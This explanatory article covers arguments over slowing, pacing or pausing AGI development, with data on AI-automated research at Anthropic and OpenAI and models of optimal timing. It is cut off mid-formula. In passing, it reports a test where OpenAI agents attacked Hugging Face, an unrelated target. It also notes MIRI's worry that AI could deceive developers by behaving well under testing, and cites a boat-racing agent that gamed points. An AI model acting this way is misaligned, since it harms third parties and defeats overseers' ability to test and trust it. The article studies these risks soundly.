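# Slowing or stalling AGI development as a route to safety, and why a pause may not hold once AI does the research

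## What would it mean for AGI development to slow, stall or pause?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, described AGI as a hypothetical level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks, which leaves open which tasks count and how skilled the humans are. Much of the debate about AGI concerns whether and when it will arrive. A separate question is how quickly developers progress toward it, and whether slower progress is safer.

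If AGI is hard to build, or if developers build it slowly on purpose, people have more time to learn how to make it safe. They can study how models fail, secure the laboratories that train them, pass laws, and find out whether the laws work.

The main objection is that once AI systems do the work of AI researchers, intense research may continue even when no progress is visible. Very many copies of a model could keep testing ideas, and if AGI depends on an insight that nobody yet has, one of them could find it with little warning. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Slow progress might therefore protect people as long as discovery depends on human researchers, but become unstable after that.

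### How AI models improve

A company makes a model by training it, which means running software on many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The software adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model performs well on a vast set of examples and practice tasks. Running the finished model means using it to answer a question or do a job, and each job takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took. The chips, data centres and power used for both are usually called compute.

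A trained model is a set of files, so its owner can run as many copies, called instances, at once as the available chips allow. A company with enough free chips can add a thousand instances without the finding, hiring and training that a thousand more human researchers would require. OpenAI already works partly in this way, with its researchers running AI agents (instances that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools). *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, reports that in October 2026 each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. During peaks, two thirds of the researchers had four or more agents working at the same time.

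Developers get better models by using more compute or by finding better methods. Finding better methods is called algorithmic progress, and it reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. The two gains multiply, so a developer that doubles both its compute and the efficiency of its methods can train a model that would have needed four times its original compute under the old methods.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing what AI researchers do, including proposing ideas, writing code, and running and judging experiments. A related phrase, recursive self-improvement, causes confusion because it has a strict and a loose sense. The Indian Express reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human intervention. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November report on its own research, defines it as the process by which AI accelerates the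 development of future AI systems. Business Standard reports OpenAI's view that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today, while Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because recursive self-improvement is under way in the loose sense but has not begun in the strict one.

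### Stall, pacing and pause

"Slowing down" covers three situations, and an argument that works for one may fail for another. In the table, "frontier" means the most capable models at a given time.

| | What brings it about | What slows or stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | The problem proves hard; nobody has chosen to stop | Noticeable improvement in capabilities | Research at full effort, construction of data centres, new training runs, use of existing models |
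| Pacing | Companies or governments limit how fast the best models improve | The rate of improvement | Training, research and releases on a slower schedule, use of existing models |
| Pause | One company, one country or many halt the improvement of frontier models | Frontier training and, in stricter versions, research into new methods | Use of existing models, safety research, and anything the terms leave out, such as chip production |

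Whether AGI development slows, stalls or pauses, people would keep using existing models. Hospitals, software firms and criminals that rely on today's AI would still have it, so the risks these models already pose would remain.

During a stall, the effort spent looking for a way forward does not fall, and may grow. The objection about automated research therefore applies most strongly to stalls, because the number of AI instances doing this work can multiply while capabilities stay flat for years. Evidence that a stall has begun is lacking. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and saw no sign of serious obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the following twelve months. METR also said it was not confident in this conclusion, having changed its understanding of the possible obstacles several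 times during the work.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take the time needed to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. According to Business Standard, a company might, for example, postpone a large training run, hold back a release, restrict access to a dangerous capability or submit to more external testing before it proceeds. NDTV Profit, in *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, describes a version with checkpoints, where a model that reaches a defined level of capability can't advance or be deployed without evidence of specific safety properties.

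A pause is a deliberate halt, which could apply only to training frontier models or to all AI research and development. If a company stops only frontier training, its researchers, human or AI, can still look for better methods using small models. A pause on all AI research and development would rule this out, but would be much harder to verify.

### Calls to slow down, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published the best-known early call for a pause. Its open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop. Amodei thinks the idea "made little sense" at the time, because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, so researchers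 could learn little from them about controlling dangerous AI. He compares the exercise to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but it applies less to legislatures and regulators, which need time however capable the models are.

By 2026 the worry had shifted towards the process that produces the models. In June Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published the following month, has 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It argues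 that such tools do not exist and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that the plan works only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 called for a slowdown, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, which he attributed mainly to its growing ability to help build the next generation. The second was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task. Amodei argued that researchers can learn a lot about what goes wrong from present models, unlike those of 2023, and that even one or two more years of work on alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) could greatly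 reduce the risk. He proposed placing evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination between governments worldwide. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Business Standard. Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express.

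In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would include "speed limits" on self-improvement, such as a mandatory waiting period between finishing a new model and using it for AI research. He again opposed a full stop, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great. He also believes that safe development is possible, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

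Advocates of a pause answered within two days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argued that getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown cannot provide enough time. He wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations for an international deal. If the talks fail because China's leadership is determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing.

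The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AGI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h when the driver needs to stop, but the second essay persuaded him that 85 km/h was the better figure. In this analogy, driving on slowly doesn't help the driver see better. Amodei's case depends on the opposite assumption, that researchers learn more about where the dangers lie from each generation of models. The dispute also depends on how long the safety problem takes to solve. Pacing might provide a year or two, but if the problem takes many years, a slowdown short enough for one country to accept will end too early.

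### How much of the research AI does already

Most of the figures come from the companies that sell the models, and the companies do not count the same thing. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic rated Claude as "leading" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. Anthropic's figure for February was under 1%. Claude did this work under human supervision, however, and Anthropic rated none of the measured work as fully autonomous, according to *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. EconoTimes quotes a sceptic, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who holds that four conditions for models to build improved successors remain unmet.

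OpenAI measures research automation by the tasks a system can complete. On 6 September it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration*, its September 2026 report, defines this as a system that can complete a clearly specified piece of research under human direction, including work that would take an experienced researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

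In its November update, OpenAI estimates how often agents succeed without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October; on tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varies widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. The "intern" therefore seems less independent than the title implies, since agents still fail most tasks that fill a working day unless a person steps in. Infobae, citing the report, adds that part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose to hand over. Still, the researchers value the tools highly. OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or,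 in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a better guide to the overall effect, because an outside body made it with access to internal data. METR spent eleven weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae reports. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. If the central estimate is right, halving Anthropic's present pace would only return the company to its earlier speed.

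Employees gave far higher figures for themselves. In informal polls, they estimated that they were around 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because the respondents put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

The estimate of a doubling also has weak points. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (standard tests of capability), and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic removed from the published text most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating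 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts on the ground that the details could give others a roadmap for going faster.

A company's own accounts can also understate acceleration. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August did so, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

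When a problem needs a new idea, where the ideas come from may matter more than how much of the routine work AI does. OpenAI researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea and said models helped to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said that the main idea was his or her own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named, and some complained that agents lack research taste and produce low-quality work that needs close checking. Infobae reports that one researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

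## Why might the difficulty of building AGI protect people?

Some dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, have done less harm than they might have because they are hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. His thought experiment suggests that people owe a good part of their safety to a physical difficulty that nobody chose.

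### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford, often considered the father of nuclear physics, had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Physicists later found that nobody can make a bomb without several kilograms of either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either one is slow, costly work.

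Bostrom imagines that this last fact were different, and that sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to cause a nuclear explosion. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing. If the US government had banned nuclear physics, the students it shut out would have speculated about the reason, and some would have guessed correctly. Scientists abroad would have discovered the method too. No government could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries. Once almost anyone could destroy a city, a few people would have done it, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

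Nine states have nuclear weapons, and experts believe no terrorist group or other non-state actor has ever had one. Bostrom partly credits treaties for this. But treaties are easier to enforce when production takes a lot of energy and a large industrial plant, so he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because a cheaper or more compact method would make weapons easier to produce.

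The difficulty of building a nuclear bomb did not stop governments that wanted one. The United States built bombs as fast as it could and used them on cities. The Soviet Union tested its own four years later, and Bostrom notes that without spies it would have taken only a year or two longer. The companies trying to build AGI resemble those governments more than the people Bostrom imagines destroying cities, since they are few and rich and each worries about coming second.

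Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk, but making the material for a bomb took a huge industrial effort, and it stayed hard after the idea became common knowledge. AGI might be hard to build because it needs enormous amounts of compute, in which case the barrier would remain for a while after the first success. But if AGI mainly needs an idea that nobody has had yet, the barrier could vanish once someone publishes, leaks or steals that idea.

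### The argument in steps

Applied to AGI, the argument runs as follows:

1. AGI could do enormous harm if it arrives before people know how to make it safe.
2. The harder AGI is to build, the later it arrives and the fewer people can build it.
3. People can use the delay to reduce the danger, and what they learn will apply to the AGI that someone eventually builds.
4. The delay lasts long enough for this work to make a difference.

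Therefore, people are safer if AGI is hard to build than if it is easy.

This conclusion is only a comparison. AGI could be hard enough to improve people's chances and still arrive too early.

The claim that AGI could do enormous harm is controversial, but anyone who rejects it doesn't need the argument. If AGI is harder to build, it will arrive later almost by definition, as long as the effort stays the same. That no longer holds if difficulty attracts more money and researchers, or if AI systems take over the research. Difficulty could help by leaving time for safety work, keeping the number of builders small, breaking progress into visible steps, or forcing builders to understand what they are making. Whether people can make good use of the delay, and whether it lasts, depends on which of these the argument relies on.

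### Time for safety work

Even people who are very pessimistic about AGI think time is valuable. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in its essay *AGI Ruin* that AGI would kill everyone if developers continue on their present course. Yet it thinks human scientists could solve the problem if they had 100 years and unlimited retries. With a textbook from a century ahead, containing the simple ideas that work in practice, they could probably build a safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in six months. Safety may have simple solutions that take decades to find, which the essay illustrates with an example from neural networks. For decades, most networks calculated each unit's output with a complicated formula called the sigmoid. Researchers then adopted a far simpler formula, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, and it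 worked much better.

Extra time solves only part of the problem as MIRI describes it. Researchers have to finish their safety work before someone builds a dangerous AGI, and they also have to succeed on the first attempt with a system that could kill everyone, because they would not get a second. More years of work on weaker systems help with that first attempt only if those systems fail in the same ways as the dangerous one.

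Another objection is that whatever makes AGI hard to build may also make safety hard to achieve. Suppose that building AGI takes 10 years and learning to make it safe takes 15, so safety comes five years late. If intelligence turns out to be twice as hard to understand and both jobs take twice as long, AGI arrives after 20 years and safety after 30. People have ten more years before AGI arrives, but the gap between AGI and safety grows from five years to ten.

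The order in which technologies arrive therefore matters as well as the date. Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection comes first or soon after. He thinks a short delay can help even if every bad technology will eventually arrive. He accepts that this is no solution where protection is much harder to develop than the dangerous technology.

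How serious this problem is for AGI depends on why AGI is hard to build. If it is hard because nobody understands intelligence well, the same ignorance will slow safety research, though legislators and security engineers can work without a theory of intelligence. If it is hard because it takes a lot of compute, builders have to wait for chips and data centres while safety researchers continue working with the models they have. Researchers have tried to estimate how much each extra year is worth using numerical models.

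### Would today's safety work carry over?

Extra years help less if researchers spend them studying the wrong kind of AI. Much current safety research concerns large language models (LLMs), systems such as Claude that learn mainly from human text. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects AGI to come from a different, undiscovered method that resembles the way the brain learns. He cites the human brain as evidence that such a method exists. He describes the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, spread over about 100 million repeating units, and notes that the design of the whole brain must fit in a fairly small genome. With that one design, people invented farming, science, computers and rockets. Byrnes believes LLMs will never become AGI, but he does not defend this belief in the essay and grants that he could be wrong.

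Switching to another kind of AI could make safety harder. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) explains that LLMs seem to pick up a rough version of ordinary human values from their training text, which developers can then adjust. An AI that learns entirely from its own trial and error has no such starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, AI agents steering boats in a racing game drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, told Transformer that people may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising models trained on human text first.

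The difficulty of building AGI could also do harm. If LLMs stall before they reach AGI, people gain time, but the design that eventually succeeds may be harder to make safe than LLMs.

Secure laboratories, experienced evaluators and legislators who understand the subject would still be useful whatever design the AI has, although Byrnes expects rules that rely on watching giant data centres to be only marginally helpful. Researchers can also prepare for a different kind of AI now, as Byrnes does by studying the brain. He argues that they have to do this while the new approach still looks obscure, because very little time would remain once it looked important. He says he feels strongly that it would be better for AGI to come later, so his objection is a reason to use the extra time differently.

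### Keeping the number of builders small

Few companies have the chips to train a frontier model, and governments can find out which ones do. Having few builders makes it easier to write rules, inspect compliance and negotiate. This helps most against deliberate misuse, the danger in Bostrom's example, where every additional person who can build a weapon raises the chance that somebody will use one. It helps less against accidents, since a single well-meaning company could cause one by losing control of its own system.

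The number of builders may not stay small either. MIRI expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world with AGI, five others will be able to as well, because chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. As the necessary compute falls, weaker actors can build AGI too. MIRI argues that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

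Byrnes is even more pessimistic. He guesses that a developer could train human-level, brain-like AGI from scratch on something like one consumer gaming chip. If so, tens of thousands of actors worldwide could build superintelligence once the method was known. His pessimism about regulation depends heavily on this figure, which comes from his own views about what the brain computes. If training required ten thousand chips, governments would have far fewer places to monitor.

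The economist Robin Hanson doubts the broader claim that mass harm is getting easier. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom's paper of the same name, he writes that he has not yet seen anyone produce data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. His demand for data is reasonable, and the evidence from AI meets it only in part. Algorithmic progress makes AI easier to build, but that does not prove that harm will rise, because defenders get the cheaper technology too.

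A barrier that lasts only a few years can still be useful. Bostrom gives the example of a dangerous biological technique that at first only specialists in one type of laboratory can use. Screening applicants to those laboratories more closely would reduce the risk for the first few years, giving governments time to prepare more lasting protection before the technique became easy. The AI equivalent would be to set up inspection and security while frontier training is still confined to a few large sites.

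### Visible steps and better understanding

If AGI is hard to build, it may arrive in stages, and people can react to each stage before the next. Amodei's case for pacing depends on this. But the stages help only if outsiders can see them, and a company's own reports may not be enough, as METR found with Anthropic's August risk report.

MIRI doubts that the most important problems will become apparent in time. An AI could become capable enough to deceive its developers by behaving well, and tests that worked on earlier models would then be falsely reassuring. MIRI guesses that around half of the safety problems of superintelligence would first appear after that point. Byrnes thinks that a new kind of AI could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with zero to 30 person-years of research, which would leave few steps to observe. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* found his arguments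 for this unconvincing and pointed out that many of the standard reasons to expect gradual progress apply just as well to AI that is not an LLM.

The idea that difficulty forces builders to understand their work has less support. It would be true if the only way to build AGI were to design each part deliberately, as researchers tried to do in the 1970s. Transformer describes how those researchers interviewed doctors about diagnosing bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. People could follow how such a program reached its decisions, but it was very limited and broke easily. Neural networks overtook this approach because developers could improve them by adding data and compute, without first working out how the network would solve the problem. When the problem got harder, developers mostly built larger models.

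Understanding a technology does not guarantee safety. Bostrom recalls that the Manhattan Project's physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. But in 1954, American scientists predicted that the thermonuclear bomb in the Castle Bravo test would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Those scientists understood their bomb far better than AI developers understand a frontier model.

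### Difficulty compared with a deliberate pause

The difficulty of building AGI constrains every company and country, including those that would refuse to sign a treaty or would sign one and cheat. Unlike a treaty, it doesn't need inspectors and can't be repealed because of an election or lobbying.

Bostrom also imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1% chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had known that ten more years of study would settle the question. Their leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not stop for a 1% risk. Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead. If the bomb had taken ten years longer to build, Germany would have faced the same delay, and neither side would have had to trust the other to wait.

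But nobody can choose when a delay caused by difficulty begins, or make it last longer. A government that declares a pause can set its terms and keep it in place until developers produce evidence of safety. If AGI is merely hard to build, the delay ends when someone works out how to build it, whether or not anyone is ready. That may come without warning. Szilard, for example, thought of the nuclear chain reaction on the same day that he read Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power.

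That uncertainty also affects how people use the time. After a long period of failure, legislators and funders may conclude that AGI was a false alarm and turn to other things, whereas during a pause everyone knows that work stopped because of the danger. Losing interest would be a serious mistake if Byrnes is right that the necessary preparation has to come before the dangerous approach looks relevant.

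Automated AI research makes it even harder to predict when the delay will end. If the doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic applied to every obstacle between current AI and AGI, a ten-year delay would shrink to five. The factor of two is only an illustration, because more research effort may not overcome some obstacles and may overcome others in much less than half the time.

Difficulty and a pause can also support each other. When building AGI takes huge data centres, governments can check a pause by monitoring a small number of sites, and the pause gives them more time before methods that need less computing power appear. But Byrnes warns that researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful can present themselves as allies of a campaign against LLMs. A pause that restricts only LLMs might then push talent and money towards the approach he fears most.

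### Is AGI hard?

All of this assumes that AGI is hard to build, and researchers disagree about that. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is among the best-known sceptics of current methods. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before he left Meta in 2025, as Transformer reports. He thinks human-level AI requires systems that learn how the world works by observing it and acting in it. Ilya Sutskever thinks the field spent 2020 to 2025 making models bigger and is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

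Neither remark implies that AGI is far off. If AGI is hard because an idea is missing, investors are now spending heavily to find it. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion. David Silver, who led research at DeepMind on learning by trial and error, raised a similar sum in April 2026 for a company that aims to build superintelligence without imitating human data.

Byrnes reserves the term AGI for a system that could write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help. He expects this in "probably 5–25 years", though he admits that nobody really knows. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, a later conversation, covers his high estimate of the chance of catastrophe and the different kind of AI he expects. The interviewer arranged it after being surprised by the progress of Anthropic's coding tool Claude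 Code.

*A Bear Case*, an essay from spring 2025, predicted that LLMs would become useful tools but never AGI, and that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would bring only subtle improvements. This prediction looks much less plausible now, given how much research and coding OpenAI and Anthropic already hand to their models. The essay's longer-term forecast, which could still prove right, is that someone will find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and that by default everyone will die within a year of that. The essay treated AGI as harder than the laboratories claimed, but found little reassurance in this because only a few insights seemed to be missing.

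Leaders of the large laboratories tend to think less is missing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in an interview quoted by Transformer that existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some innovation. He put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still needed at roughly 50%. Transformer itself says there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, getting from present AI to superintelligence takes what Byrnes describes as millions of person-years of research. That is an enormous amount of labour, but the world still changes radically within months because AI systems supply it. Byrnes expects a similarly abrupt change, but because he thinks very little work will remain once someone has the right idea.

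Dates for these milestones are hard to compare because the bars differ so much. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that is a far lower bar than Byrnes's, since a system could run excellent experiments and still be unable to found a company. The lower bar may matter more for the argument from difficulty, because an automated researcher could work on whatever still separates it from AGI. Marblestone makes this point to Transformer about continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends, which current LLMs lack. He says a scaled-up LLM need not have that ability, because it "might invent a way" to get it. He doubts this will happen soon, since he thinks LLMs will struggle to go beyond the methods that produced them. Others in the field are betting on automated AI researchers within a year or two.

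## How much safety does extra time buy?

A year's delay makes people safer only if the danger from AI falls during that year by more than the harm caused by waiting. That depends mainly on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Several authors have instead worked out what would follow from different guesses about that rate.

### State risk and step risk

State risk is the danger per month of having AI of a given capability. A model in use might act against its developers' intentions on any day, so the total danger grows for as long as the model runs. Step risk is the danger of moving up to a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability rises, regardless of how long the rise takes. Bostrom introduced the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Binder (2021) notes in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*.

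Suppose AI has ten steps left to climb, each step carries a 2% risk, and each month of operation carries another 0.5%. At one step a month, the risks add up to 25 points: 20 from the steps and 5 from the ten months. At half the speed the steps still contribute 20 points, but twenty months contribute 10, so the slowdown has raised the total to 30. (Adding risks like this overstates the probability a little, but the comparison holds.)

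Safety research can reverse this. If each month of research removes 8% of the remaining risk, the totals become about 18 points at full speed and 16 at half speed. If it removes only 4%, the totals are about equal. The case for slowing down therefore depends on safety research progressing fast enough to outweigh the risk from the extra months of exposure.

A pause stops step risk completely while it lasts, but the state risk of existing models continues.

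### What a year of waiting costs

A delay also leaves people exposed to dangers other than AI. If a safe superintelligence could cure diseases and help prevent wars, everyone who dies during the delay misses the benefit. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives rough figures for these dangers in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He also assumes a 0.1% chance each year of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, which comes to roughly 10% over a century.

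He then assumes that safe superintelligence would remove both dangers entirely, which makes the case against delay as strong as possible. Even so, another year of delay needs to cut the risk from misaligned AI by only 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. The lower end applies to someone who cares only whether civilisation survives, and the upper end to someone who counts the deaths of people now alive.

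Suppose that launching superintelligence today had a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that a year's work would reduce this to 18%. Waiting a year would lower each living person's risk from the launch by 2 percentage points, but expose them to a 0.75% chance of dying before it. The added risk from waiting is slightly less than 0.75 points, because anyone who died during the year would have had a 20% chance of being killed by an immediate launch anyway.

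Carlsmith thinks the first years of a delay would pass this test easily, because researchers would start with the easiest problems. He expects at least a few years to be worthwhile, and perhaps many more. But the same arithmetic counts against an endless pause. If the risk from AI is only 1%, removing it completely gains one percentage point, which ten years of background risk at 0.1% a year would cancel out. For someone counting individual deaths, 16 months would be enough to cancel it. Carlsmith therefore objects to campaigners who would keep a pause in place until someone produces a formal proof of safety or nearly everyone agrees. Binder's simple model supports the same conclusion. He was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

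The background risks may also change during the delay. Each year of waiting becomes more dangerous if AI makes biological weapons easier to build, and less dangerous if existing AI tools help to cure diseases.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a similar calculation but counts only people now alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation.

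His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

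which is true for any risk below about 97%. This startling figure comes largely from the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

The best time to launch AGI depends on the starting risk and how quickly safety research reduces it. Bostrom supposes that research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining AI risk each year, while people die of other causes at a rate of 2.5% a year. The best time to launch is when another year's fall in AI risk no longer outweighs that year's deaths among people who would have survived the launch. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the best delay is 2.6 years, when the risk has fallen to about 3.4%. If research removes only 10% of the risk each year, the best delay is eight months, and at 1% there should be no delay. Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is very high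 and progress is neither fast nor negligible. With a starting risk of 80% and progress of 10% a year, the best delay is almost 14 years.

These results are sensitive to the model's assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch at once.

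Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but it is more than three times the share of people who now die each year. Carlsmith's 0.75% is the better figure for a delay of a few years, and using it in Bostrom's formula lengthens the 2.6-year delay to about 4.4 years.

Bostrom's preference for a late pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a more elaborate model. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have a system ready for use, they can test it directly and have it help with the safety work. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall". In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months after AGI becomes possible, then at 25% for a year, and much more slowly after that. If AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the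 best plan is to pause for about nine months when it arrives. If people could also choose the arrival date, the best plan would be to bring AGI forward by the full five years and then pause for about 16 months.

He doesn't present this as a policy recommendation, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, work might move into secret military projects, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Jack Clark's summary in *Import AI 445* (2026) is that a pause might make sense at the very end, but is risky.

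Häggström was much more hostile. In *Full speed ahead* he treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That reading is fair to the paper's advice to reach AGI quickly, but less so to its advice to pause afterwards.

Other critics object to leaving out future people. Carlsmith calls this a "morally glaring omission", because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a very slim chance of immortality. Another commenter defended Bostrom, arguing that few people vote, save or have children as if the distant future mattered much to them. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a plausible moral view and would not endorse it as a complete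 view.

This moral disagreement matters most for long delays. Even someone who counts only people now alive should accept another year if it reduces AI risk by about a percentage point. Concern for future generations decides the question later, when safety research has slowed down and each extra year reduces risk by only a few tenths of a point.

### Gan's model of the takeoff

Bostrom's model treats the launch as a single event. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) instead tracks risk month by month through the takeoff. Gan defines the takeoff as the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In Gan's model, a laboratory's total compute doubles every six months, and the laboratory divides it between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer.

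Capability, *F*, rises from 0 at the beginning of the takeoff to 1 at the end. In Gan's main scenario its speed is

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*),

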